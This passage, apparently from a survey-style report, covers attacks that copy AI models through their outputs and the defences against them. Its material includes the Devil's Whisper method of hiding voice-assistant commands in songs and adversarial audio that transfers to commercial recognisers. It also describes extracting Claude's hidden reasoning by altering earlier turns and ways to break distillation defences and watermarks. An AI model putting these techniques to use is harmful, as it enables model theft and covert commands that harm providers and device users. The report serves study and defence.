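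| Detecting unusual queries | Honest queries resemble the training data | Customers send material for many different tasks |
| Watermarks | Secret inputs produce chosen labels | There are no labels to choose |
| Testing whether a suspect model learned from the owner's data | Training examples lie further from the decision boundary | There is no decision boundary |
| Making suspicious customers solve computing puzzles | Class probabilities show how much each answer reveals | Vectors are not probabilities |

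Some of these ideas can be adapted. Adding random noise to the vectors lowered the copy's performance by up to 10% and that of honest customers' models by 1% to 2%, but the attacker in this test did not try to counter the noise. The researchers adapted the fourth defence by replacing the distance from the boundary with the encoder's training loss, but this gave much weaker evidence of theft than the original method gives for classifiers. They considered watermarks the most promising option if the owner hides the pattern in the vectors themselves. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) develops this approach, which the section on defences discusses.

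*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) proposes a defence for encoders. It is based on the premise that the vectors for one task occupy a small part of the space of possible vectors, while an attacker wants examples from all of it. The provider estimates how much of the space each customer's queries have covered and degrades the answers as coverage grows. A company that indexes a broad web collection might therefore look like an attacker. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* reports an attack that gets past B4B and yields an encoder almost as good as the original.

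Tamber and colleagues recommend building commercial encoders on a starting model that outsiders can't guess, and withholding details such as the tokeniser. They also point out that Cohere had released its vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR, which gave attackers free training data.

Keeping an encoder's identity secret has become harder, even in search systems that never show a vector. Raelijohn and colleagues send odd queries, such as random letters or the instruction "Short answer only", and compare the documents returned with those each of several known encoders would retrieve. They use the same Jaccard measure as the attack on speech encoders and rule out any candidate whose set of documents differs.

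In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested a similar attack on 53 encoders, 19 of which the attacker had access to. The attack was right every time when the system showed its full ranking, and in 92.5% of attempts when the system showed only an answer written by a language model. An attacker who knows the name of an openly available encoder can download it instead of copying it. Neither attack was designed to find out which public model a private encoder started from, which Tamber and colleagues advise companies to keep secret.

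## Copying speech recognisers and synthetic voices

A speech recogniser usually returns only the words, whereas the speech encoders in the previous section return a vector for every slice of audio. For a ten-second recording, the output may be a sentence of 25 words, without word timings or confidence scores. The copy must therefore learn which sounds correspond to which words from the recording and its transcript alone.

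### Learning from a transcript without timing

Recognisers built on encoders such as HuBERT are commonly trained with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each slice of audio, the copy assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. Merging adjacent repeated letters and then removing the blanks turns a sequence of these symbols, one per slice, into a transcript. Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that produce the victim's transcript.

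Suppose the victim transcribes a very short recording as "go", and the copy gives these probabilities:

| Slice | g | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five sequences produce "go": g-g-o, g-o-o, g-blank-o, g-o-blank and blank-g-o. Their probabilities add to 0.688, so the loss is −ln(0.688) = 0.37. The attacker is never told which of the five is right. Over many recordings, the copy can still learn the timing, because similar sounds recur where the transcripts contain a "g".

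Other recognisers generate the transcript token by token, as a translation system does. An attacker can train a copy of one with the same loss used to copy a chatbot, but the input is a recording instead of a written query.

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate, the measure from the section on ensembles. If someone says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "please turn of the light now", the transcript has one wrong word, one missing and one added. Three errors in six spoken words give a rate of 50%. An attacker can measure the copy's agreement with the victim, instead of its accuracy, by using the victim's transcript in place of the correct one.

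The measure also counts harmless differences in style as errors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's open recogniser, Whisper, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They standardised all transcripts before scoring them, which cut the measured error rate by up to half on several datasets.

### How well machine transcripts train a recogniser

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack that copies a whole commercial recogniser through its transcripts. The best measure of what such an attack might achieve comes from the distillation of Whisper, an open recogniser. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used the largest version of Whisper, with 1.55 billion parameters, to transcribe about 21,000 hours of public recordings. They discarded every machine transcript whose word error rate against the human transcript exceeded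 10%, and trained a student model half Whisper's size on the rest. On short recordings from four collections not used in training, the student's word error rate was 10.1%, compared with 9.1% for Whisper.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained students in shorter runs on parts of the data. The table shows the students' word error rates on new recordings from the training collections and from other collections.

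| Hours of audio | Training collections | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | 17.1% | 13.8% |
| 871 | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,742 | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| 3,483 | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| 6,966 | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| 13,933 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| All (about 21,000) | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| Whisper itself | 12.8% | 5.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 3,500 hours. At the 2019 Google prices used earlier, transcribing that much audio would cost about $5,000, and transcribing all of it about $31,000.

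An attacker who has only transcripts should expect worse results than Gandhi and colleagues, who copied Whisper's entire encoder into the student and left it unchanged during training. When they kept only half of the encoder's layers, the error rate on other datasets rose from 7.4% to 10.5%. They also trained the student to match Whisper's probabilities for every possible next token, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

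The filter also depended on human transcripts, but an attacker might not need them. With no filter, the error rate on other collections was 9.1%. Removing only the worst 6% of transcripts, those that differed from the human version by more than 80%, lowered the error rate to 7.5%. The strict 10% rule removed 45% of the data and lowered the error rate only slightly more, to 7.4%. An attacker could probably catch many of the worst transcripts by looking for endlessly repeated phrases or by comparing the victim's output with that of a free recogniser. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024) develops filters that need no human labels.

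The experiment by Prakash and colleagues, described in the section on ensembles, is better evidence for transcripts alone, because machine transcripts of audiobooks worked about as well as human ones.

On long recordings, the student was about as accurate as its teacher, Whisper, but made different errors. Whisper got 11.7% of words wrong and the student 11.6%. Whisper added more words that nobody had spoken (3.3% against 2.1%), while the student more often wrote the wrong word (5.3% against 3.9%).

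### Why OpenAI removed machine transcripts

To train Whisper, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They found that other speech recognisers had produced many of the transcripts, and removed as many of these as they could so that Whisper would not learn what they called "transcript-ese".

Recognisers of the time often left out details that were hard to infer from sound, such as commas, question marks, capitalisation and paragraph breaks. The filters checked for signs of this. A transcript entirely in capitals, for example, was very unlikely to be human. After training an early model, the team also inspected large sources where it made many errors, and found more machine captions that the filters had missed.

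To show that machine transcripts can do harm, Radford and colleagues cite translation research, which found that training on a mixture of human and machine text made systems significantly worse. Gandhi and colleagues valued machine transcripts because they gave nine differently formatted datasets one consistent style. Radford's team at OpenAI was trying to build a better recogniser than those already available, so learning those systems' habits could only hold it back, whereas Gandhi and colleagues wanted a student that behaved like its teacher. An attacker who wants a substitute for one service has the same aim as Gandhi and colleagues, and would accept the service's punctuation along with its vocabulary.

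### A partial copy that helped hide commands in songs

An attacker who wants to fool a recogniser doesn't need a copy that can transcribe everything. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil’s Whisper*, altered songs so that voice assistants would hear a command in them while people heard only music. They thought it almost impossible to copy a commercial recogniser completely, so they copied its behaviour on ten phrases, such as "turn off the light". The attack ran as follows:

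1. The attacker generates the ten commands with speech synthesisers, in 14 voices, then changes their speed and adds noise.
2. The attacker sends the clips to the victim and keeps those that it transcribes correctly and with high confidence. About 1,500 queries yield some 4.6 hours of audio.
3. The attacker trains a small recogniser on these clips and about seven hours of ordinary speech.
4. The attacker gradually alters a song, using the gradients of a larger open recogniser called Kaldi ASpIRE, then those of the copy, then those of Kaldi again.
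5. At intervals, the attacker sends the altered song to the victim to see whether it hears the command.

The program checks more often as more words of the command match. If *s* words match, it waits for *T*/(*s* + 1) changes, rounded down, before the next check. For example, if *T* = 30 and two words, "the door", are recognised from "open the door", it checks again after 10 changes.

The table gives the number of commands, out of ten, for which at least one altered song worked. The first five victims received the song as a file, and the other four picked it up from a loudspeaker.

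| Victim | Kaldi alone | Kaldi and the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, voice command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft Bing | 2 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 |
| Google Assistant | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |

The copy was of little use by itself, but it helped to correct a better model. Chen and colleagues trained a copy on 24 hours of audio from 5,100 queries, and alone it produced a working attack song for only one of four commands on Google's voice command model. Combining the better model, Kaldi, with a small recogniser that had not been trained on the victim's outputs also worked for only one of the four.

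This extraction was also unusually easy because the attacker already knew the words in every clip and needed the victim's answers only to learn which distorted versions it could recognise. The attacker selected clips using confidence scores, which all the services returned at the time. *A Practical Black-Box Attack Against Autonomous Speech Recognition Model* describes a substitute model trained without such scores, but for recognisers of short spoken commands, which answer with a label from a fixed list.

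### Adversarial audio that needs no copy

The *Devil's Whisper* tests date from 2019, and attackers have since found ways to attack recognisers without first copying them. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (*Watch What You Pretrain For*, 2022) altered 85 recordings so that two public recognisers, based on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, would output a sentence the attacker chose. They used a third public model to decide when to stop, then played the results to 12 other recognisers they had not queried.

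Their success rate was one minus the word error rate between the recogniser's output and the attacker's sentence. It depended on how the recogniser had been pretrained:

| Recognisers tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on audiobooks, like the two public models | 50% to 81% |
| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other or additional speech | 20% and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

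Earlier work on older designs had found almost no transfer, even between recognisers trained identically. Olivier and colleagues argue that self-supervised pretraining leads different models to rely on similar features of the sound, so a change that misleads one also misleads another. Further tests on Wav2Vec2 models with and without pretraining supported this, although pretraining did not guarantee transfer. Models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of labelled speech were poor stand-ins for stronger ones.

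The 12 recognisers were public models, but later attacks worked on commercial services. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised each recording against several different public recognisers in turn. They report 100% success on four online services without queries during the attack. *ALIF* (2024) reached 95.8% success on four cloud services with 35 queries per recording. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker again has a public model and no access to the target while preparing the audio.

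Attackers who want to fool a recogniser therefore have much less reason to copy it than in 2019. The commercial motive has probably weakened too, since anyone can download Whisper. A service that handles a rare language or specialised vocabulary much better than the free models would be a more attractive target, as Google's Nepali translations were.

### Training one synthesiser on another's speech

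In speech synthesis, unlike speech recognition, the attacker sends text and receives audio. Each query yields a training example in the form of a sentence paired with a recording of it. Someone who builds a synthesiser from human recordings has to find clean audio and transcribe it, while the attacker already has the exact text. *RAPID* (2026) describes the equivalent attack on image generators, in which the attacker collects prompts and pictures and often trains an open model on them.

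In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou and colleagues tested how much a small synthesiser can learn this way. Their teachers were open models, so this was not an attack. The student, Matcha-TTS, had 21 million parameters, while the teachers had at least 500 million. The student learned from about 100 hours of one teacher's speech.

The researchers measured clarity by having Whisper transcribe the generated speech and computing the word error rate. They measured likeness to a given speaker by comparing vectors from a speaker encoder, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. ChatTTS cannot imitate a given speaker, so it has no likeness score.

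| Source of the training speech | Teacher: error rate, likeness | Student: error rate, likeness |
|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2 | 4.6%, 0.54 | 3.5%, 0.40 |
| CosyVoice2 | 4.1%, 0.69 | 5.0%, 0.38 |
| ChatTTS | 9.4%, – | 9.0%, 0.28 |
| Human recordings | – | 4.4%, 0.39 |

The student of XTTS-v2 produced clearer speech than both its teacher and a student trained on human recordings, perhaps because synthetic speech contains less background noise. It was much worse than its teacher at imitating particular people. The best teacher did not produce the best student, so an attacker could not be sure of getting the best copy by picking the service that sounds best.

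The number of speakers mattered more than the number of sentences. Clarity improved little beyond 50 speakers, but likeness kept improving up to about 500. With the total amount of speech held constant, 285 different texts were nearly as good as thousands, since they contained almost all the sounds of English.

An attacker could find that many voices by combining services. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses speech collected from nine commercial synthesisers to train detectors of fake audio. It lists 568 voices, including 274 from Google, 116 from Microsoft and 10 each from OpenAI and ElevenLabs.

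### Kokoro and the speech of closed services

At least one widely used synthesiser was trained partly on the output of commercial ones. Kokoro is a free model with 82 million parameters, and its information page, *Kokoro 82M*, shows about two million downloads in a month. The developer, hexgrad, lists the training data there as audio in the public domain or under permissive licences, along with synthetic speech "generated by closed TTS models from large providers". Version 1.0, released in January 2025, was trained on a few hundred hours of audio and offers 54 voices in eight languages. Training this version and the previous one cost about $1,000 in total.

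In *[DATA] Synthetic Data Trade Offer*, hexgrad asked people for speech from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs. Anyone who supplied at least an hour of approved audio in one voice would receive a matching voice for Kokoro, if the training succeeded. hexgrad expected the labels to be nearly perfect, because contributors would know the text they had sent to the service.

The offer shows what hexgrad was looking for but does not establish what went into the model. On the model's page, hexgrad does not name the closed services, or state how much of the audio came from them or whether they had agreed. It is therefore unclear whether Kokoro is a case of extraction in the sense used here. It was also not built to match any single victim. Still, this method of collection would be hard for a provider to notice, because if many customers each contribute a few hours of speech, no account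 needs to send an unusual number of queries.

### Copying a model and cloning a voice

Copying a synthesis model is different from cloning a person's voice. To clone a voice, someone gives a synthesiser recordings of the person. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) describes ByteDance's service, which transcribes the uploaded recordings and trains the new voice on the text and audio. The service works as intended, and the speaker is the one who may be harmed. In model extraction, the attacker wants to copy the system's ability to read any text aloud well, and the victim is the company that owns the system.

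An attacker can copy a speech model without cloning a particular person's voice, and vice versa. The student model of XTTS-v2 produced clear speech but imitated individual speakers poorly, and hexgrad excluded "custom voice clones" from Kokoro's training data. When a service's voices are based on real actors, however, a copy trained on those voices may reproduce both the model and the actors' voices.

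Research on protecting synthesisers has mostly considered threats other than copying through queries. In *TTS-Guard*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a fingerprint for proving who owns a synthesis model, but they assume the thief starts with a leaked copy of the model file. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have copied a commercial synthesiser through queries and measured how closely the copy matches the original.

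The same is true of spoken-dialogue models, which listen to a person and answer aloud. A copy would have to learn both what to say and how to say it, including pauses, tone and when to let the other person speak. An attacker could train a text model on transcripts of the answers, as with a chatbot, and a synthesiser on the audio. But this split would discard any link between the user's tone of voice and the model's reply, and nobody seems to have tested how many recorded conversations a copy would need to learn that link.

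## Defences: detecting queries, degrading answers and marking copies

A provider has to sell answers that customers find useful, and useful answers can also train a copy of its model. The provider can try to recognise an attacker's queries and refuse them, make its answers less useful as training data, or hide a pattern in them that will later show up in a copy.

### Queries that no customer would send

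The first detectors assumed that an attacker's queries look odd. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, tracks how far apart each customer's queries are. For every new query, it finds the nearest earlier query that the victim put in the same category and records the distance. Honest customers' distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An attacker who makes new queries by slightly altering old ones produces a cluster of tiny distances alongside some large ones. PRADA checks the shape with a standard measure, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

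*W* = (Σ *aᵢdᵢ*)² / Σ (*dᵢ* − *d̄*)²,

where the *dᵢ* are the distances in ascending order, *d̄* is their average and the *aᵢ* are fixed weights derived from the normal distribution. A value near 1 means a good fit, and PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold. Here are two invented customers, with far fewer queries than a real test would need:

| Customer | Distances | *W* |
|---|---|---|
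| Honest | 4.1, 4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 5.9 | 0.99 |
| Attacker altering earlier queries | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 5.0, 5.2 | 0.70 |

In tests on image classifiers, PRADA caught every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms. But an attacker who draws queries from a pool of real photographs or sentences doesn't produce the cluster of tiny distances between queries that PRADA detects. ActiveThief does this, and Pal and colleagues found that it escaped PRADA. PRADA also examines each customer separately, so an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts leaves it fewer to analyse in each.

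Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real text inputs from the nonsense queries they had used to copy BERT models. The classifier took the victim model's internal vectors and scores as input. It was right about 99% of the time on the kinds of nonsense it had been trained to recognise.

Even that accuracy may be too low for a busy service. Suppose a provider receives a million legitimate queries and 1,000 nonsense ones from an attacker in a day, and the classifier labels 99% of each correctly. It flags 990 of the attacker's queries and 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct. The provider could look for accounts with many alarms instead of blocking single queries.

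A detector has little to find when the attacker sends ordinary text. Xuanli He and colleagues copied a sentiment classifier almost perfectly using Amazon reviews, which an honest customer might also send. Krishna and colleagues concluded that their detector stopped naive attackers but not those who adapted to it.

### Patterns across accounts

People who copy chatbots mostly send sensible questions, so providers now look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic says a single prompt from a distillation campaign can look harmless, while thousands of variations from coordinated accounts reveal the campaign's purpose. According to AI News, Anthropic's countermeasures include traffic classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting", which recognises customers by how they use the service.

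Anthropic also tightened access to Claude's reasoning after the campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026. Anthropic's interface returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which customers send back with each new message so Claude can continue where it left off. Attackers could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation.

As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, the service now checks that the earlier messages, tools and instructions have not changed since Claude produced the block. If they have, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to drop the block. The rule covers every account on the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four older models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. On some models, a block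 also works only for the account that created it and for linked accounts, so an attacker whose account Anthropic has banned can't easily continue with the same transcripts from another account.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that such measures had cut "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by around 90% to 99%. The quoted wording is from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report.

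Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates, and nobody outside the company has measured it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The estimates concern actors Anthropic has identified as distillers, so they may miss undetected attackers. The company also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new measures and did not know how long the results would last.

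Cutting harvested tokens by 99% does not necessarily make copies 99% worse. In the *s1* experiment, training on 1,000 reasoning traces sharply raised a model's mathematics scores. A campaign that used to collect a million traces would still get 10,000 after a 99% cut. The reduction should matter more to an attacker who needs examples of many different skills, or who wants fresh traces from each new model.

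These defences also burden honest developers. Radar Digital reports a stated false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers. If that is a share of honest requests, a developer who sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked. On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for some blocked requests, including ones its distillation classifiers stop. Developers whose programs shorten or rewrite old messages must either change those programs or drop the thinking blocks, and dropping the blocks can significantly increase the tokens they pay for.

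### Hiding and altering scores

A provider that can't tell attackers from customers can make every answer less informative. Hiding scores works well against attackers who calculate a model's parameters, and providers restricted scores after researchers recovered the last layers of OpenAI models. It does little against attackers who train a copy on the model's answers. Krishna and colleagues found this when they trained copies on hard labels alone.

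A provider can return false scores, but to avoid harming customers it would have to keep the top category correct and distort only the probabilities. An attacker can ignore those probabilities and train on the top category, so this defence can protect the model no better than hiding the scores altogether.

Changing the labels a service returns would directly hurt its customers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theory also suggests that random changes mainly raise the number of queries an attacker needs. Wallace and colleagues tried choosing translations that would push a copy's training in the wrong direction. The copies got worse, but the service's own translations also lost some quality and took longer to produce.

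### Rewriting, corrupting and withholding answers

A provider can alter the whole text of a chatbot's response. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this. The victim was the open model Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks, each once, and trained the copy on the responses.

One defence had another model paraphrase every answer. A second had the victim write plausible wrong answers to replace some of its original ones. Others cut answers off after a certain length or returned only the result, without the reasoning. The table shows the copy's scores under eight of the ten conditions, including no defence. The last column gives the victim's score on mathematics after the defence altered its answers, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

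| Defence | Copy: mathematics | Copy: programming | Copy: conversation (out of 10) | Victim: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 78% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut after 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |
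| Cut after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing the answers did almost nothing to protect the model, because a correct solution is still correct when paraphrased and the copy learns the same thing from it. Paraphrasing did harm honest programmers, because the paraphrasing model broke some of the code, and the victim's programming score fell by 9% to 12%. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones reduced the victim's performance far more than the copy's. The difference between 91.5% and 93.9% on the programming test may well be chance, since it amounts to only four of the 164 problems.

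Removing the reasoning from the victim's answers was the only defence with a large effect, and only on mathematics. The copy scored lower than the same model had before it was trained on the victim's answers. Jiang suggests that answers without working taught it to skip the steps. In programming, removing the reasoning hid less because the finished code contains the solution.

The victim's fall to 12.6% is strange, however. The defence removes the steps after the victim has finished its work, so correct answers should stay correct. The stripping probably also removed or garbled many final answers, or left them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the experiment overstates how much a more careful version of the defence would harm honest users, and possibly how much it would harm a copy. Users who want to learn from the steps or check them would still be worse off, which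 a test of final answers does not measure.

These results apply to an attacker who does not clean the data, and one who checked the answers could discard many of the wrong ones. The victim and the copy also came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier, so a defence might work somewhat better against a copy of a different design.

### Antidistillation sampling

Instead of rewriting a finished answer, a provider can influence each token as the model writes it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The method looks for tokens that the victim considers likely and that would also harm a copy trained on them. It draws each next token *y* with a probability proportional to

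exp[(1/τ) · log *v*(*y*) + λ · Δ(*y*)],

where *v*(*y*) is the victim's normal probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ(*y*) estimates how much training on the token would increase the copy's errors. As one of the developers explained in a discussion on Hugging Face, the first term keeps the victim's preferred tokens likely, while the second favours those that would do the most damage. The provider sets the balance with λ, and at zero the method has no effect.

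The provider doesn't have the attacker's model, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model. It first works out the direction *g* in which changing the stand-in's parameters θ would most increase its errors on some task, such as mathematics. It then compares the stand-in's probability *s* for each token before and after a tiny step in that direction:

Δ(*y*) ≈ [log *s*(*y*; θ + ε*g*) − log *s*(*y*; θ)] / ε.

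If the slightly worse stand-in finds a token more likely, then training a model to write that token should push it in the same bad direction. Suppose the victim is choosing between three tokens, with a temperature of 1:

| Token | Δ | Probability, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 60% | 54% | 32% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33% | 44% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 24% |

With a small λ, the victim model still usually outputs token A, which was originally its most probable token, but with a larger λ it does so only a third of the time. If token A was the correct next step in a calculation, paying customers as well as the attacker may get a wrong answer.

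### How strong an attacker to assume

Whether antidistillation sampling works depends on what the attacker may do. The original evaluation involved an attacker who sends each question once and trains on the raw answers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about any such defence should specify three things about the attacker:

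- the query budget *Q*, or how many requests the attacker can send
- the data budget *D*, or how many different questions the attacker has
- the interface, meaning what the service lets customers control and what it returns.

They repeated the original experiment with 5,231 school mathematics questions. The victim was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the copy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They considered only settings of λ at which the victim still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly. In that range, the defence had appeared to lower the copy's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the victim's by 20%.

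Much of that advantage disappeared when the attacker applied simple cleaning to the collected text, which requires no further queries. Training on the raw answers had made the copy worse under some settings, but training on the cleaned answers improved it under every setting in the range.

Sending more requests for the same questions also helped the attacker. At the three weakest settings, sending twice as many requests as there were questions brought the copy's accuracy almost back to its level without the defence. When the service also let the customer supply the start of an answer, an attacker with a large enough budget could largely overcome all the settings tested. Anthropic has removed this feature from its newer models, while DeepSeek still offers it.

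There is a good argument for granting the attacker those extra requests. If the defence makes a model right only 70% of the time, an honest customer who retries until the answer is right will need about 1.4 attempts per question on average (1/0.7). The provider can hardly forbid these retries, because its own defence made them necessary. The more the defence degrades the answers, the more requests the provider has to allow everyone, including the attacker. Libon and colleagues found that a budget set this way was enough for near-complete recovery at the stronger settings.

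They also warn that companies and lawmakers might rely on a defence without knowing which attackers it stops. Some commercial products already use defences that alter answers. Leaked source code showed that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could add invented tools to a model's instructions and replace some of its intermediate reasoning with summaries.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

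Most tests of these defences end when the copy has finished learning from the victim's answers, but a serious competitor would probably then train it with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this further training in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

They first compared distillation and reinforcement learning on mathematics. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation increased the range of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes more reliable. It can only reward solutions that the model sometimes produces, even if that is once in 50 attempts.

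They then applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a victim with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a copy with 0.5 billion.

| Strength | Fall in the victim's performance | Effect on the copy after distillation | Effect after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than an undefended copy | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Worse than an undefended copy | Almost none |
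| High | 86% | Worse than an undefended copy | Still worse |

At low and mild strength, the copy ended up almost as good as one trained on undefended answers, and better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The altered answers lowered the copy's accuracy for a while, but it apparently still learned enough from them to get started. The high setting remained effective because it made the victim's answers of little use to anybody. No provider could sell such a service, and even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

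OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, but this defence did no better. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand such summaries into approximate reasoning and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. The copy started out behind one trained on the full reasoning of an open victim, but after reinforcement learning the gap essentially disappeared on the harder tests. They found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, they had no full reasoning for comparison. They informed all three companies, which agreed to publication.

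An attacker's approximation of the victim model's reasoning is useful if it sometimes helps the copy solve harder problems, even if it doesn't match the original. Summarising the reasoning can still keep passwords and other sensitive details from leaking, and it forces the attacker to do extra work.

The experiments used small models and covered only mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Reinforcement learning would be harder to apply to essays or medical advice, so altered answers might do more lasting damage there, though nobody has shown this.

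Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence that works on one answer at a time to fail in the same way, because a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof and an attacker who wants training data send the same request, and leaving out steps harms both. They make an exception for narrow subjects where a provider is willing to refuse questions. Anthropic, for instance, blocks cybersecurity questions to its Claude Fable 5 model, which reportedly hindered one attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. For other subjects, they recommend looking for groups of related queries while an attack is under way. As a step in that direction, Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

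### Planting wrong answers

If an attacker succeeds in copying a model, the owner may still be able to prove it later. Krishna and colleagues tested a simple watermark on their MNLI and SQuAD models. The victim model gave deliberately wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries, and the owner kept a list of them. The MNLI model shuffled its probabilities so that a wrong category came first, and the SQuAD model returned a single word that had little or nothing in common with the real answer.

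With as many queries as in the main experiment, about 393 of the 392,702 answers for MNLI and 88 of the 87,599 for SQuAD are planted. So few errors hardly affected the copies' accuracy on normal test questions. But a large network can memorise individual examples, and the copies repeated many of the planted answers, particularly after longer training. Copies trained on unmarked answers rarely gave them. An owner who suspects a competitor of copying can therefore send the listed queries to the competitor's model and count how many responses match the planted answers.

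How many matches are enough depends on how often an innocent model would give the same wrong answer. Suppose the owner sends 100 marked queries and an unrelated model matches each planted answer with a probability of 5%. The owner should expect about five matches by chance. The probability of 15 or more is

Σₖ₌₁₅¹⁰⁰ C(100, *k*) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00014,

or about 1 in 7,400. That would be strong evidence against a single suspect. If the owner screened 10,000 unrelated models in this way, however, one or two would probably reach 15 matches by chance, so a wide search calls for a higher threshold. The 5% is also an assumption. The owner would have to measure it on models known to be innocent, and models that start from the same public encoder may share unusual mistakes.

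Honest customers receive the planted errors too. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be tolerable for film reviews but not for a service that sorts medical reports. The mark also relies on the copy memorising these errors, so an attacker who expects it can limit memorisation during training or train the copy further on other data. Krishna and colleagues judged this defence, like their query classifier, ineffective against such attackers.

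### Watermarks in text and embeddings

A chatbot can carry a mark without giving wrong answers, because it usually has several good ways to continue a sentence. Libon and colleagues cite *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) as an example. At each position, a secret rule based on the preceding text divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly raises the logits of the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* of them, the evidence for a watermark is

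*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T* · γ · (1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, *z* is 30/√50 = 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. Short factual answers are harder to mark because they leave the model little choice of words.

A copy trained on marked text can pick up the preference for green tokens without memorising any particular answer, much as the translation copies picked up their victims' preferred phrasings. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such training even when only 5% of the training text was marked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that so strong a signal would arise by chance.

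An attacker can weaken this kind of mark by paraphrasing the text before training on it. Javaheri and colleagues point out that methods relying on subtle patterns in generated text often break when someone rephrases it. Jiang's results suggest that paraphrasing would barely reduce the quality of the copy, since copies trained on paraphrased answers were about as good as the others.

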